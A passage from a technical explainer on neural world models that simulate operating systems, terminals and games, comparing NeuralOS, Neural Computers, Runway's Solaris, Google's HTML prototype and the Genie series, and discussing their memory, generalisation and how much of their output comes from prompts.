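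How much work this would save depends on where the footage comes from. Anyone can record Doom because it already exists. For a program that nobody has written, someone would have to produce footage of its response to every relevant click and key, perhaps with a mock-up. A simple form might need little footage, but a spreadsheet would need enough for the model to learn arithmetic from pictures of numbers.

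Fabricated footage does not appear to be harder to learn than real footage. After about 48 hours of training on a single GPU, the version of NeuralOS compared with DIAMOND could open and close Doom but could not yet open the Home folder, a real part of the recorded desktop. The paper does not give the number of Doom demonstrations, so the game may have appeared more often than the Home folder. The change to a game screen may also have been easier to learn. The researchers measured the error of opening and closing only for the four installed programs, so the evidence for Doom is mainly example sequences.

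None of this shows that NeuralOS can generate a program absent from its training data. To test that, researchers could retrain it without any Doom footage, put the Doom icon in the starting picture and double-click it. The model would then have to rely on the icon and its training on other programs. If it behaved like Kang and colleagues' models of moving balls, it might well open a familiar window, such as the Home folder. A new window with working buttons would be much stronger evidence of generalisation than the Doom demonstration, even if the window had nothing to do with Doom.

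A user can install a program on an ordinary computer while it is running, but adding Doom to NeuralOS required new data and further training. An earlier version of the paper listed installing new software among the open problems. The published version drops that item and includes Doom, but a user still cannot add a program while the model is running. Some later terminal and desktop models accept new material during use through a written prompt, and models of games can accept it through a starting picture that was not in their training data.

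### Remembering a folder for longer than in training

The folder test contains no new program, but it does involve delays longer than any in the training data. A user creates a folder, and the model must later show whether the folder exists when recent frames no longer reveal the answer. In training, the gap between these two events was eight frames, about half a second, and no training window was longer than 64 frames. The test used gaps of 64, 128 and 256 frames. The longest lasts 17 seconds, which is 32 times the gap in training and four times the longest training window.

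This is extrapolation in duration, because the model was trained on folders but not on such long gaps. A model limited to the past 64 frames could not solve the longer cases, because the folder's creation would no longer be in its input. NeuralOS can solve them only if the RNN's memory retains the information or the previous frame contains some small trace of it.

The model's recall was between 0.52 and 0.62 at the three gaps. Recall is the share of existing folders that the model correctly shows:

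`recall = folders correctly shown / (folders correctly shown + folders missed)`

For every 100 sessions in which the user had created a folder, the model showed the folder in 52 to 62 and left it out of the rest. It rarely showed a folder that the user had not created.

What NeuralOS shows depends on what the user did much earlier. It had a recall of 0.57 for the folder and made few false positives. A model with no memory of the folder could reach the same recall by showing one at random in 57% of all sessions, but it would then also show one in 57% of the sessions where none existed.

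The two possible outputs are not equally informative. Take a recall of 0.57 and, purely for illustration, a false positive rate of 0.05. If half of all users create a folder, the probability that a folder shown by the model really exists is

`0.57 / (0.57 + 0.05) = 0.92`

When the model shows no folder, the probability that none exists is only

`0.95 / (0.95 + 0.43) = 0.69`

Under these assumptions, a folder's appearance on the screen would be a fairly reliable sign that it should be there, but its absence would often be an error. A real computer's file system would be useless if it lost two in five new folders.

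Recall was similar at all three gaps, which suggests that the model often fails to store the folder in the first place, or loses it early, and keeps most of the folders that survive this period. If its memory started out perfect and faded at a constant rate, then even if recall were 0.62 after 64 frames, the highest value observed at any gap, it would fall to 0.62⁴, or 0.15, after 256. The lowest recall observed was 0.52. The paper does not state the number of test sessions, so small differences between the gaps may be noise.

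In some sessions, the model tracked a folder that recent frames did not reveal. At least for this one fact, that meets the stricter definition of a world model, which requires hidden state. The evidence is behavioural, since Rivard and colleagues did not locate the folder in the RNN's activations or change those activations to see whether the folder would appear or vanish. They also tested only whether the folder existed, a single yes-or-no fact. Remembering its name, or which of several folders contains a file, would require the model to store much more over the same number of frames.

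## Neural Computers and Solaris: how much of a new screen comes from the prompt

NeuralOS receives no written instructions, so everything it draws comes from its training recordings, earlier frames and the user's mouse and keyboard input. Two newer systems also receive a text prompt, which can describe a program or an object that no training recording contains. The prompt makes new content easier to produce but harder to credit to the video model, because it may already contain the answer shown on the screen.

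Meta AI and KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, built a model of a computer terminal that got 4% of simple sums right with ordinary prompts and 83% after the researchers rewrote the prompts. Solaris, a system from the video company Runway, generates interactive shops, rooms and science lessons that nobody has programmed. A language model writes its prompts, and Runway has published no test of what the video model can do without them.

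### A computer made of video frames

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, propose a machine in which a single neural network takes over the work of the processor, the memory and the screen. They describe it with two equations:

`h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t, u_t)`

`x_(t+1) ~ G(h_t)`

Here x_t is the current frame, u_t is the user's input or prompt, and h_t is the state of the computer. F updates the state, and G generates the next frame from it. The symbol ~ means the frame is a random sample from the probabilities G assigns. If a user has typed "l" and now presses "s", F has to record that the line reads "ls", and G has to display it. When the user presses Enter, F must also determine which files the command lists.

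NeuralOS matches these equations closely, with its RNN as F and its renderer as G. The prototypes that Zhuge and colleagues built do not separate the two jobs as clearly. The researchers fine-tuned the video backbone Wan2.1 on terminal recordings and, separately, on desktop recordings. In both models, the state h_t is the video's latents, so there is no separate memory like NeuralOS's.

The terminal model receives a first frame and a caption for the whole clip. In one of its two datasets, the caption is the script of the session, such as "type python, press Enter, type print(values), press Enter". The model therefore has every keystroke before it draws anything, whereas a real computer has to respond to each key without receiving the next one in advance.

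The desktop model receives mouse and keyboard input frame by frame, but this input also comes from recordings. Zhuge and colleagues call their evaluation open-loop because nobody reacts to the generated screen. If the model opens a menu 20 pixels too low, a live user would move the cursor down to the right item, but the recorded cursor goes to where the item was on the real screen, and the click misses. Recorded input can also make the task easier. For example, when the recorded user starts typing a web address, this is a strong hint that a browser should be open, even if the model failed to open one.

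### Text accuracy on the terminal

The larger terminal dataset contains about 1,100 hours of public recordings from asciinema, a site where programmers share terminal sessions. The researchers cut them into 823,989 clips of about five seconds. A language model then wrote captions in three styles, from a loose summary to a near-transcript of the screen. The other dataset comes from scripts that the researchers ran in isolated environments. It has about 78,000 clips of routine tasks, such as installing software, and about 50,000 clips of arithmetic in Python. The researchers trained a separate model on each dataset.

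More detailed captions made the generated screens much more accurate. PSNR, which measures in decibels how closely the pixels of two pictures match, rose from 21.90 decibels with summaries to 26.89 with near-transcripts, so the squared error fell by more than two-thirds. A near-transcript contains many of the exact words on the screen, so the model can copy them into the picture instead of predicting them.

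For the scripted clips, the researchers also checked the text itself. A text-recognition program read up to five frames from each generated clip and the matching frames from the real one. The score for a frame is

`character accuracy = max(0, 1 − d / |s|)`

where |s| is the number of characters in the real text and d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. If the real line is "Total: 85" and the generated one is "Total: 35", one of nine characters is wrong and the score is 0.89, even though the result is useless.

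Training raised character accuracy from 0.03 to 0.54, so the generated text still needed about 46 corrections for every 100 characters. The share of lines that matched exactly rose from 0.01 to 0.31. A line counts as a match only if it is in the right position, so one extra line at the top of the screen makes every line below it count as wrong.

The errors seem to be concentrated in some lines. If each character had an independent 54% chance of being right, a ten-character line would be correct only 0.2% of the time (0.54¹⁰), but almost a third of all lines were correct. The scores combine typed commands, which the caption spells out, with the computer's output, which the model may have to infer.

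Pixel-based scores levelled off after about 25,000 training steps, but character accuracy kept rising, from 0.33 at 20,000 steps to 0.54 at 60,000. As with NeuralOS, a picture can match the real screen closely while the text on it is wrong.

### One sum with two prompts

In the arithmetic test, the model has to supply part of the text itself. Zhuge and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of the training data and tested each model on 100 of them.

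| Model | Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 before fine-tuning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Terminal model (fine-tuned Wan2.1) | Ordinary | 4% |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | Ordinary | 2% |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Ordinary | 71% |
| Terminal model (fine-tuned Wan2.1) | Rewritten | 83% |

Arithmetic is a good test of generalisation because each problem has one right answer, and a similar training clip is little help in finding it. A clip of 37 + 47 looks almost the same as a clip of 37 + 48, but a model that imitated the first clip to solve the second problem would show 84 instead of 85.

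In an invented example, the ordinary caption lists the keystrokes that open Python, type "37 + 48" and press Enter. The model can copy the sum from the caption, but the result appears nowhere in its input. It has learned from its training clips that a short number comes next, so it draws one, perhaps 83 instead of the correct 85.

Now suppose someone rewrites the caption to include the terminal's output, 85. Drawing the result is now the same kind of task as drawing the addition problem. The network's weights haven't changed, but it no longer needs to do the addition.

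The training data had prepared the model for such prompts. About half of the captions for the arithmetic clips contained the correct answer, which the researchers included so that the model would learn to draw results reliably. For those clips, the model could simply copy the number from the caption. It could predict the results in the other half only by calculating them, and the score of 4% suggests that it learned very little arithmetic.

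Zhuge and colleagues therefore interpret the 83% as evidence that prompts can steer the model and that the model faithfully renders what they contain. They do not treat it as clear evidence that the network itself does arithmetic, because a rewritten prompt can contain strong hints or even a result that another system calculated.

The model's 83% score when the prompt helps suggests that its 4% score with ordinary prompts comes mostly from wrong answers, not illegible digits. If it had worked out every answer by itself and drawn the answers equally well, it would have scored about 83% with ordinary prompts too. By this rough estimate, it had the right answer to only 4/83, or about 5%, of the problems.

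Zhuge and colleagues also suggest, more ambitiously, that a model could learn from many spreadsheets how typed values change them, and then correctly update a spreadsheet that was not in its training data. Adding two numbers on a terminal is a much simpler version of that task, and their current model did not learn it from tens of thousands of examples.

### Where Sora 2's answers may come from

Zhuge and colleagues list three possible explanations for Sora 2's score of 71% on arithmetic. They favour the one in which a language model solves the problem and puts the answer in the prompt before the video model starts, because rewriting prompts had such a large effect on their own model. The other two are that Sora 2 has a stronger base model trained on similar data, or that it had additional training by trial and error. Either of these could mean that a video model can learn arithmetic.

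Epoch AI, a research organisation, raised the same possibility after testing Sora 2 on ten multiple-choice science questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos*, Sora 2 scored 55%, compared with 72% for the language model GPT-5. It answered by generating a professor who holds up a sheet with the answer. Other video systems rewrite prompts, but The Decoder notes that nobody has confirmed that Sora does. Google's Veo service can also rewrite prompts, but Veo 3.1 scored only 2% on the sums, so a rewriter does not guarantee that the prompt will contain the answer.

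Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) give more detailed evidence in *Thinking with Video*. They asked Sora 2 to write out solutions on screen and speak the final answer. On a set of school competition problems, the spoken answer was right 92% of the time and the written answer in the last frame 67% of the time. Sora 2 did about as well on altered versions of maths problems, so it had probably not just memorised them. But it struggled to write a fully correct solution, even though its answers were usually right. This would make sense if a language model produced the answer and the video model filled in the working. Tong and colleagues also suggest that a prompt rewriter may be a source of these abilities.

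In visual puzzles, the drawn answers were more accurate than the spoken ones. One puzzle involves judging which arc continues another. Sora 2 spoke the right option in 12% of its videos, but in 68% it marked the right option in most of the sampled frames. If a language model had solved the puzzle and written the answer into the prompt, the spoken answers should have been about as accurate as the drawn ones. The video model itself therefore seems to contribute much more to these puzzles than to the maths problems.

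### Desktop recordings with and without a goal

For the desktop model, Zhuge and colleagues compared three sets of recordings: about 1,000 hours of slow random activity, about 400 hours of fast random activity, and about 110 hours of the AI model Claude operating the desktop to complete tasks. They scored the results with FVD, a version of FID for video, where lower is better.

| Training data | Approximate hours | FVD |
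|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0 | 149.61 |
| Fast random activity | 400 | 48.17 |
| Slow random activity | 1,000 | 20.37 |
| Claude completing tasks | 110 | 14.72 |

The 110 hours of goal-directed recordings gave the best result on this and two other measures of picture quality. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that a clear relation between actions and results matters more than the amount of data. In the fast random recordings, the cursor moves an average of 195 pixels per frame, compared with about 4 when Claude controls it, so it is much harder to learn which movement or click caused a change.

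This seems to conflict with NeuralOS, which needed random recordings to unlearn the close-button shortcut. An open-loop test on purposeful recordings could not detect such a shortcut, since the recorded user nearly always clicks the button after approaching it. A model trained on goal-directed data may therefore produce better pictures and still learn the wrong cause of a screen change. The paper does not specify whether all three models were tested on the same clips, and calm sessions are also easier to predict than frantic ones.

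The desktop experiments include a visual counterpart to the rewritten prompts. When the model received the cursor's position as coordinates, it drew the cursor in the right place only 8.7% of the time, and a richer numerical code raised this to 13.5%. The researchers then gave the model a picture of the cursor, already in the right place, for every frame, and added a training penalty for errors in that area. Accuracy rose to 98.7%. The model learned to preserve a cursor that its input already showed, which is useful for a working interface but requires little prediction.

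### Solaris and its language model

Runway presented Solaris on 31 August 2026 and published a technical paper the next day. Runway's Solaris is unrelated to the multiplayer Minecraft model of the same name, which Savva, Michel and colleagues published in *Solaris* in February 2026.

Alaluf, Avrahami and colleagues (2026) call Solaris an interface world model. A user can start with a picture of a clothes shop, for example, and drag a shirt onto a photograph of themselves. Solaris then draws the shirt on the person, frame by frame, although no program defines what dragging a shirt should do. NeuralOS learned to reproduce a particular desktop, so researchers could compare its windows with the real ones. Solaris has no existing software to reproduce, which gives it more freedom but leaves researchers with no correct screen to compare its output against.

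Solaris is adapted from Gen-4.5, Runway's general video generator. It takes clicks and drags as input, along with text and images. When it generates a frame, the only actions it receives are those that have already happened. It learned from its training data how such actions change a picture.

An ordinary video generator refines a whole clip over dozens of denoising steps, which takes seconds or minutes. An interface stops feeling interactive after a delay of about half a second, so Runway converted the model in three stages:

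1. It trained the model to generate frames autoregressively.
2. It used distillation, which trains a fast model to match the results of a slow one, to reduce dozens of denoising steps to a few.
3. It trained the fast model on its own outputs.

The last stage addresses exposure bias, as scheduled sampling does in NeuralOS. Runway says the result runs at interactive speeds at 720p, but it gives no measured delay. The Rundown's *Runway’s Solaris tests whether live AI video can become an interface* points out that smooth video does not guarantee a quick response. Another Runway product generates 24 frames per second, yet its server takes 1.75 seconds to respond after a user stops speaking.

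A separate language model determines what an interaction should do. It tracks the session, interprets the user's requests, chooses whether to change the current scene or move to a new one, and writes the prompts that guide the video model. In one of Runway's examples, the same drag across the same X-ray of a hand either zooms in on the wrist or measures the hand, depending on the instructions.

This division of labour makes it hard to tell what the video model has learned. In another of Runway's examples, a chemistry lesson, the user drags a flame onto different materials to see how they burn. Suppose one of them is a copper salt, which turns a flame green. If the language model writes a prompt that mentions a green flame, the chemistry comes from the language model, and the video model contributes the fire's movement and light. If the language model writes only that the flame touches the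 salt, a green flame would be evidence that the video model has learned something about copper. Runway has not published the prompts behind its examples.

Runway also hasn't described the training data for Solaris. According to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, it built the forerunners of Solaris, the GWM-1 models, by training Gen-4.5 further on domain-specific data that it did not disclose. The technical paper for Solaris doesn't specify whether the training clips show real software, people moving objects, synthetic demonstrations or some mixture. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether dragging a shirt onto a person is new to the model or appeared in thousands of those clips.

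### What Runway's study measured

Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) reports a study in which people compared Solaris with interfaces coded by Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. Both systems started from the same picture and received the same request. The 250 participants saw 30 examples and gave nearly 7,500 judgements.

| Question | Solaris preferred | Coded interface preferred | Equal |
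|---|---|---|---|
| Which better follows the instruction? | 61% | 24% | 13% |
| Which behaves more naturally in the scene? | 71% | 21% | 6% |

The technical paper gives slightly different figures for the same study, 62% to 25% and 72% to 21%. Rounding may explain the difference, since the rows in the announcement add up to only 98%.

With this many judgements, the preference is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. The choice of examples is a bigger problem, because the 250 people judged only 30 scenes. The two that Runway published suit a video model well. In one, a click makes objects float upwards, and in the other, the camera sweeps from a lighthouse balcony to the waves below. Code that starts from a single flat picture has no information about what lies outside that picture. A request to sort a price list or correct an address might have produced the opposite preference.

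Even a fair sample of requests would not measure novelty. Floating objects and sweeping camera movements are common in films, so Gen-4.5's training data may include many examples of both. Participants couldn't know which scenes resembled the training data, and nobody asked them to judge the resemblance.

The question about following instructions comes closer to measuring correctness, but it only compares two results, and both could be wrong. For a lesson on combustion, someone would have to check whether each material burns as shown. The question about natural behaviour may even favour a mistake, if the wrong reaction looks more lifelike than a crude animation of the right one.

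The study also tests a whole system, so participants may credit the video model for good instructions from the language model. The published results do not separate the two models' contributions.

In another test, Runway asked language models to recreate 30 interfaces in code, each from a screenshot, and found that all the models lost detail, especially in photographs. Alaluf and colleagues argue that Solaris avoids this loss because it works directly on the picture. That is true of the first frame, which the user supplies, but the test does not measure how well Solaris preserves that frame's details over several minutes.

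Runway names four main limits:

- **Text:** Solaris cannot yet generate stable, readable text in real time. Runway suggests that a slower image model could draw screens with a lot of text.
- **Trust:** In a lesson or a shop, "a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer". For now, Runway relies on the starting picture, which can show real products, to keep the scene accurate.
- **Long sessions:** The appearance and meaning of a scene can drift during extended use.
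- **Accessibility and integration:** Screen readers and other software still need a way to work with an interface that consists only of pixels.

Runway also acknowledges that generating every frame costs more than serving an ordinary web page, and The Rundown notes that Runway has not published the cost of a session. Solaris is available only to people who request early access, and no independent test appears to have been published.

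### Screens written as code

A language model can also generate new screens without a video model. *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, June 2025) describes a Google prototype in which the language model writes each screen as HTML, the code used for web pages, and the browser displays it.

Each request to the model combines a fixed set of rules with a short record of the user's last action. The rules, which the developers call the UI constitution, specify such things as window style and home screen layout. If the user saves a note, the record contains the button's name, the note's text and the program's name. The developers can also add a list of earlier actions, so a calculator opened after a visit to a shopping site may differ from one opened after a visit to a travel site.

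By default, the prototype has no lasting memory of its screens. A user who opens the same folder twice may find different files in it, because the model generates the folder from scratch each time. To fix this, the developers store every generated screen and show the stored copy when the user returns. This solves the problem NeuralOS had with its folders, but with ordinary software instead of a network's memory.

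| System | What decides the content of a new screen | What draws it | What preserves earlier content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal model of Zhuge and colleagues | Caption and fine-tuned video model | The same video model | Latents of the current clip |
| Solaris | Language model, with details from the video model | Video model | Language model's record of the session, and earlier frames |
| Google's prototype | Language model | Browser | List of past actions and stored screens |

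In Google's prototype, new content must come from the language model and its instructions, because the browser only displays what the code specifies. If the screen shows the wrong answer to a sum, the mistake is in the code, where a developer can find it. Text is always sharp, but the prototype is less suited to dragging a shirt onto a photograph or moving a lamp to change how its light falls across a room.

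In later work on the same idea, Google Research's *Generative UI* reports that raters strongly preferred interfaces written by a language model to the model's standard answers, as long as they ignored generation time. This does not conflict with Runway's result, because Runway compared Solaris with coded interfaces.

### A test that varies only the prompt

To separate the contributions of the prompt and the renderer, researchers could keep the starting picture, the user's actions and the video model the same and change only the text that reaches the video model. They would need to record this text after any automatic rewriting. For the sum 37 + 48, they could use three versions:

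| Prompt | If the model calculates | If it only draws what the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the sum | 85 | An arbitrary number |
| Also states that the terminal prints 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Also states that the terminal prints 95 | 85 or 95 | 95 |

The version with only the addition problem is the most informative. In the second row, the correct answer could come from the prompt or from the model's own addition. The false answer is useful mainly if the model shows 85 anyway, because a model that can add might still follow an instruction to print 95. Li and colleagues learned more from false inputs in the lamp experiment, where the picture also showed the lamp's length and the models mostly relied on the picture.

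If S is the share of correct results, the two contributions are

`renderer = S(question only) − S(guessing)`

`prompt = S(answer supplied) − S(question only)`

In the experiment by Zhuge and colleagues, the renderer contributes at most 4 percentage points and the prompt contributes 79, assuming that guessing scores close to zero and that every rewritten prompt contained the answer.

Runway could run the same test on Solaris using physical events with known outcomes. For example, a user might lower a glass over a burning candle. The researchers would write one prompt with only the glass and the candle, a second that adds that the flame goes out, and a third that adds that it keeps burning. They would switch off the language model so that it could not add the outcome. If the flame shrinks and goes out under the first prompt, the behaviour came from the video model.

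An invented program has no single correct window, so it needs a different scoring method. Researchers could double-click the program's icon twice, once with a prompt that says only that the program opens and once with a full description. People who see the prompt and the starting picture, but not the video, would list everything that the window has to contain. Judges would then look for features that behave consistently but are not on the list, since these must come from the video model. Examples include a scroll bar that moves the text and a button that responds the same way every time.

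The researchers could also give the same prompts and pictures to a second video model with different training. Features in both versions probably come from the prompt or from conventions both models have learned, while features in only one suggest an influence from that model's own training. For Solaris, this test would not show whether the video model had generalised or remembered a similar program from its undisclosed data. Zhuge and colleagues could go further with their terminal model by removing a type of calculation from the fine-tuning clips, retraining the model and repeating the test.

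## Genie and its successors: playable worlds from unseen pictures

Google DeepMind's Genie models start from a picture or written description, as Solaris does, and turn it into a place the user can move through. The first version, from 2024, made sketches and photographs behave like simple platform games. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, generates photorealistic scenes with sound. Much of what is new in such a world comes from the user's picture or prompt, but the model has to generate the response to each key press and everything outside the picture.

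Published measurements show that simple movement controls can carry over to unfamiliar scenes. There is much less evidence that the generated worlds keep their contents over time or follow rules beyond movement.

### Controls learned without labels

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on internet videos of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level. They collected 55 million 16-second clips and kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. The clips run at 10 frames per second and measure only 160 × 90 pixels. They don't record which buttons the player pressed, so the model had to learn from the video alone what a player can do.

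Genie consists of three networks. A tokenizer divides each frame into about 900 patches of 4 × 4 pixels and represents the frame with tokens drawn from a fixed list of 1,024 codes. A latent action model infers what the player did between two frames. A dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame. It does this by filling in missing tokens, whereas a diffusion model removes noise.

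The latent action model has an encoder E and a decoder D. During training, the encoder receives the frames so far and also the next frame, and has to describe the change with one of eight codes. The decoder receives only the earlier frames and the codes, and has to reconstruct the next frame:

`a_t = the code nearest to E(x_1, …, x_t, x_(t+1))`

`x̂_(t+1) = D(x_1, …, x_t, a_1, …, a_t)`

Here x_t is the frame at step t, a_t is the code for the change that follows it, and x̂_(t+1) is the reconstruction.

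The codes can serve as controls because there are only eight of them. Each code carries three bits of information, whereas a frame's 900 tokens, with 1,024 possible values each, can carry 9,000 bits. The encoder therefore cannot pass the whole next frame to the decoder. It reduces the error most by using the code for whatever the decoder cannot predict from the earlier frames.

When a character is standing on a ledge, the earlier frames show the bricks, the sky and the character, but not whether the player is about to press left, right or jump. Using different codes for these movements helps the decoder a great deal. The codes aren't guaranteed to represent the player's movements, since an enemy that turns at random is also unpredictable. But the player's character often causes the largest changes on the screen, partly because the view scrolls with it.

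After training, Bruce and colleagues discard the latent action model except for its table of eight codes, and the user chooses the codes instead. If somebody draws a stick figure on a ledge and assigns a key to each code, one step of the game works like this:

1. The tokenizer converts the sketch into tokens.
2. The user presses the key for code 3, and the program looks up the 32 numbers that represent this code.
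3. The dynamics model receives the tokens and the 32 numbers. The next frame starts out blank, and the model fills in its tokens over 25 passes.
4. The tokenizer's own decoder turns the tokens into a picture in which the figure has, ideally, moved.
5. The new tokens join the history, and the process repeats with the next key press.

The user has to try code 3 to find out what it does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. They report that each code kept its meaning across different starting pictures.

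### What the tests of Genie measured

To measure control, Bruce and colleagues regenerated real clips in two ways. One version used the codes that the latent action model had inferred from the clip, and the other used random codes. The score is the difference in how well the two versions match the real frame:

`Δ_t PSNR = PSNR(x_t, x̂_t) − PSNR(x_t, x̂′_t)`

Here x̂_t is the frame generated with the inferred codes and x̂′_t the frame generated with random ones, after t = 4 steps. If the codes had no effect, the score would be about zero. A version of Genie with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 decibels, so random codes increased the squared error by about 55%. When the latent action model received tokens instead of the original pixels, the score fell to 1.33, possibly because the tokens had lost some information about movement.

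The score shows that the codes affect the picture, but not that a particular code always makes the character jump. It also requires a real clip for comparison, and no real clip shows how a sketch should move.

The researchers therefore judged Genie's results on unfamiliar pictures by eye, using sketches, photographs and images from a text-to-image model. One set of examples shows each starting picture next to the frame after four repeats of one action, or 0.4 seconds at the training frame rate. The characters clearly move, but Bruce and colleagues give no success rate.

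Although these pictures look unlike the training videos, Genie animates them with similar movements. In one generated landscape, the foreground shifted farther than the background as the view moved, an effect called parallax. Bruce and colleagues present this as an emergent ability to handle three-dimensional scenes, but also note that parallax is common in platform games. The simplest explanation is that Genie applies familiar motion to unfamiliar shapes. This is generalisation, but it gives no reason to expect that Genie would make a photographed dog move like a dog.

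An experiment with the platform game CoinRun tested only the latent action model on unfamiliar footage. Bruce and colleagues used the model to label videos of expert play with codes, then trained an agent to predict the code for each situation. They translated the codes into real buttons using a small set of recordings that included the button presses. With as few as 200 such samples, the agent completed as many levels as one trained on the experts' real actions. The translation ignores what is on the screen, so each code must have had much the same meaning throughout the game. Bruce and colleagues say the model had "almost certainly" never encountered CoinRun, but they cannot be sure because the training videos came from the internet.

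Genie generated about one frame per second and could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. If a player walked past a tree and came back two seconds later, the model had no record of the tree.

### Separating the controls from the look of a game

Genie learned both appearance and control from the same platform-game videos. To let a user walk through a realistic forest, developers need forest video with a record of the user's input, which hardly any internet video has. *GameFactory* (Yu, Qin et al., 2025) instead took the scenes from a pretrained video model and the controls from 70 hours of Minecraft gameplay.

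A script played the game, pressing keys and moving the mouse at random in forests, plains and deserts. The backbone was a text-to-video diffusion transformer with about 1 billion parameters.

Ordinary fine-tuning on this footage would teach the backbone to make everything look like Minecraft. The training loss covers the whole picture, so the model can reduce it by learning to draw blocky trees as well as by learning what the keys do. Yu and colleagues therefore trained different parts of the model in separate phases:

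| Phase | What the researchers train or change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The backbone, on varied video | Learn what many kinds of scene look like |
| 1 | A small removable set of added weights, called a LoRA | Learn the look of Minecraft |
| 2 | A separate action module, with everything else frozen | Learn the effects of keys and mouse |
| 3 | No training; they remove the LoRA and keep the action module | Control scenes that do not look like Minecraft |

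By phase 2, the LoRA already accounts for the blocky trees, so the action module can reduce the loss mainly by learning the controls.

The module takes in key presses through attention, like words in a prompt, but combines mouse movements directly with the video data. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention weakens the effect of a signal's size, which matters for a mouse because a long movement should turn the view farther than a short one. The video followed the camera path more accurately with this mixed design than when either method was used for both inputs.

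To test the controls, the researchers compared the camera's estimated path in each generated video with its path in a reference video. They also compared the optical flow, which is the movement of each pixel between frames. Lower error is better on both measures.

| Training method | Scenes | Camera error | Optical flow error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate phases | Minecraft | 0.084 | 43.5 |
| Separate phases | Other scenes | 0.100 | 54.1 |
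| Single phase | Other scenes | 0.113 | 76.0 |

With separate phases, the camera error was 19% higher outside Minecraft than inside it, and the flow error was 24% higher. With a single phase, the increases were 35% and 75%. Some of the extra flow error may be unrelated to control, because the same step forward shifts a nearby chair much more on screen than a distant mountain.

The effect of a control can also change with the scene. Yu and colleagues prompted the model for a view from behind a steering wheel on a racing track. Moving the mouse sideways, which turns the player's head in Minecraft, steered the car. The keys for walking sideways and backwards had much less effect. The action module probably signals a turn of the view, and the backbone generates the kind of turn it learned from driving videos.

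Yu and colleagues regard the weaker keys as a sensible adaptation because racing drivers rarely need them. But real cars can reverse, so the example also suggests that the backbone can override a command that is unusual for the scene. This is one example, and the researchers did not measure how often such adaptations occur.

GameFactory carries the ability to move and look around over to new scenes, but it cannot yet generate a new game with its own rules. One prompt puts a gun in the player's hands in a forest of cherry trees, but none of the seven keys fires it. In Minecraft scenes, the model learned to stop at walls because the script had often walked into them. Yu and colleagues say that handling objects, long memory and real-time generation are among the unsolved problems.

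### Leaving the familiar parts of a single game

The 2024 models GameNGen and Oasis each imitate only one game, and Yu and colleagues classify both as unable to generalise to new scenes. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues built GameNGen to simulate Doom (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024). They trained an AI agent to play the game and recorded its sessions, about 900 hours according to the survey *World Models*. They then trained a diffusion model to predict each frame from past frames and actions. GameNGen runs at 20 frames per second, and people who watched short clips were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing them from the real game, even when the clips came after five minutes of generated play.

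The survey says that GameNGen keeps enemies consistent and counts ammunition correctly. But heise online's *Genie 3* reports that within seconds the model loses track of the remaining ammunition and of enemies that are out of view. Neither account includes measurements of these abilities. Both may be partly right, since a model can copy the ammunition count from one frame to the next while it stays on the screen, but has no image to copy for an enemy behind the player.

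Oasis, from the companies Decart and Etched, imitates Minecraft. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, observed that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made Oasis lose the player's surroundings and create a new world. Views of the sky are ordinary in Minecraft, so the input is familiar, but the same sky could be above thousands of different places. If the model has no other record of where the player was, any of them is a reasonable continuation. The new landscape may look flawless, but the sequence is not world-consistent, because looking up does not move a player to another place.

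Unfamiliar actions cause a different kind of failure. Yu and colleagues compared their scripted recordings with VPT, a collection of Minecraft videos recorded by human players. People rarely walk backwards, so the backward key makes up only 0.3% of the key presses in VPT, compared with 50% for the forward key. When a model was trained on VPT, the character in its videos stood still in response to the backward key and moved forward when it should have jumped on the spot. A model trained on the scripted recordings, in which the four direction keys are equally common, generated both actions correctly. Its camera error within Minecraft was 0.084, compared with 0.132 for the model trained on human play.

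This resembles the close-button shortcut in NeuralOS, which random recordings also reduced.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a way to train AI agents in an unlimited range of new worlds. The model turns any starting image into a three-dimensional environment. According to Willison, it at least partly solves the problem he had found in Oasis, because it can remember parts of the world.

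Genie 3 followed in August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that generates a world from a text prompt at 24 frames per second and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Its 720p frames each have 64 times as many pixels as the original Genie's. Users can also type changes during a session, such as adding a waterfall to a cliff. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that the model uses techniques from Veo 3, Google's video generator.

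At launch, only selected researchers and creative professionals could use Genie 3. The Decoder listed limits including a restricted set of actions and unreliable scenes with several independent agents. Google later gave paying subscribers access through Project Genie, a tool for creating interactive worlds from prompts.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as Google's first real-time world model with built-in sound, currently available only to selected testers. Users can type instructions to change the weather, move the camera or add a character, and the characters can speak.

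The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. A one-minute limit for Genie 3 is hard to reconcile with the "few minutes" DeepMind claimed for it in 2025. One minute may be the public version's session limit rather than how long the model can keep a scene consistent. Without a published test, the two claims do not show whether Genie 4 has a better memory.

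Genie 4 also depends on other models. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says that Gemini Omni anchors the appearance and behaviour of the world, while other Gemini models help keep it coherent. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini adapts each typed instruction to the current scene. A Gemini model can also monitor the simulation, divide a task into steps and check that each step has happened.

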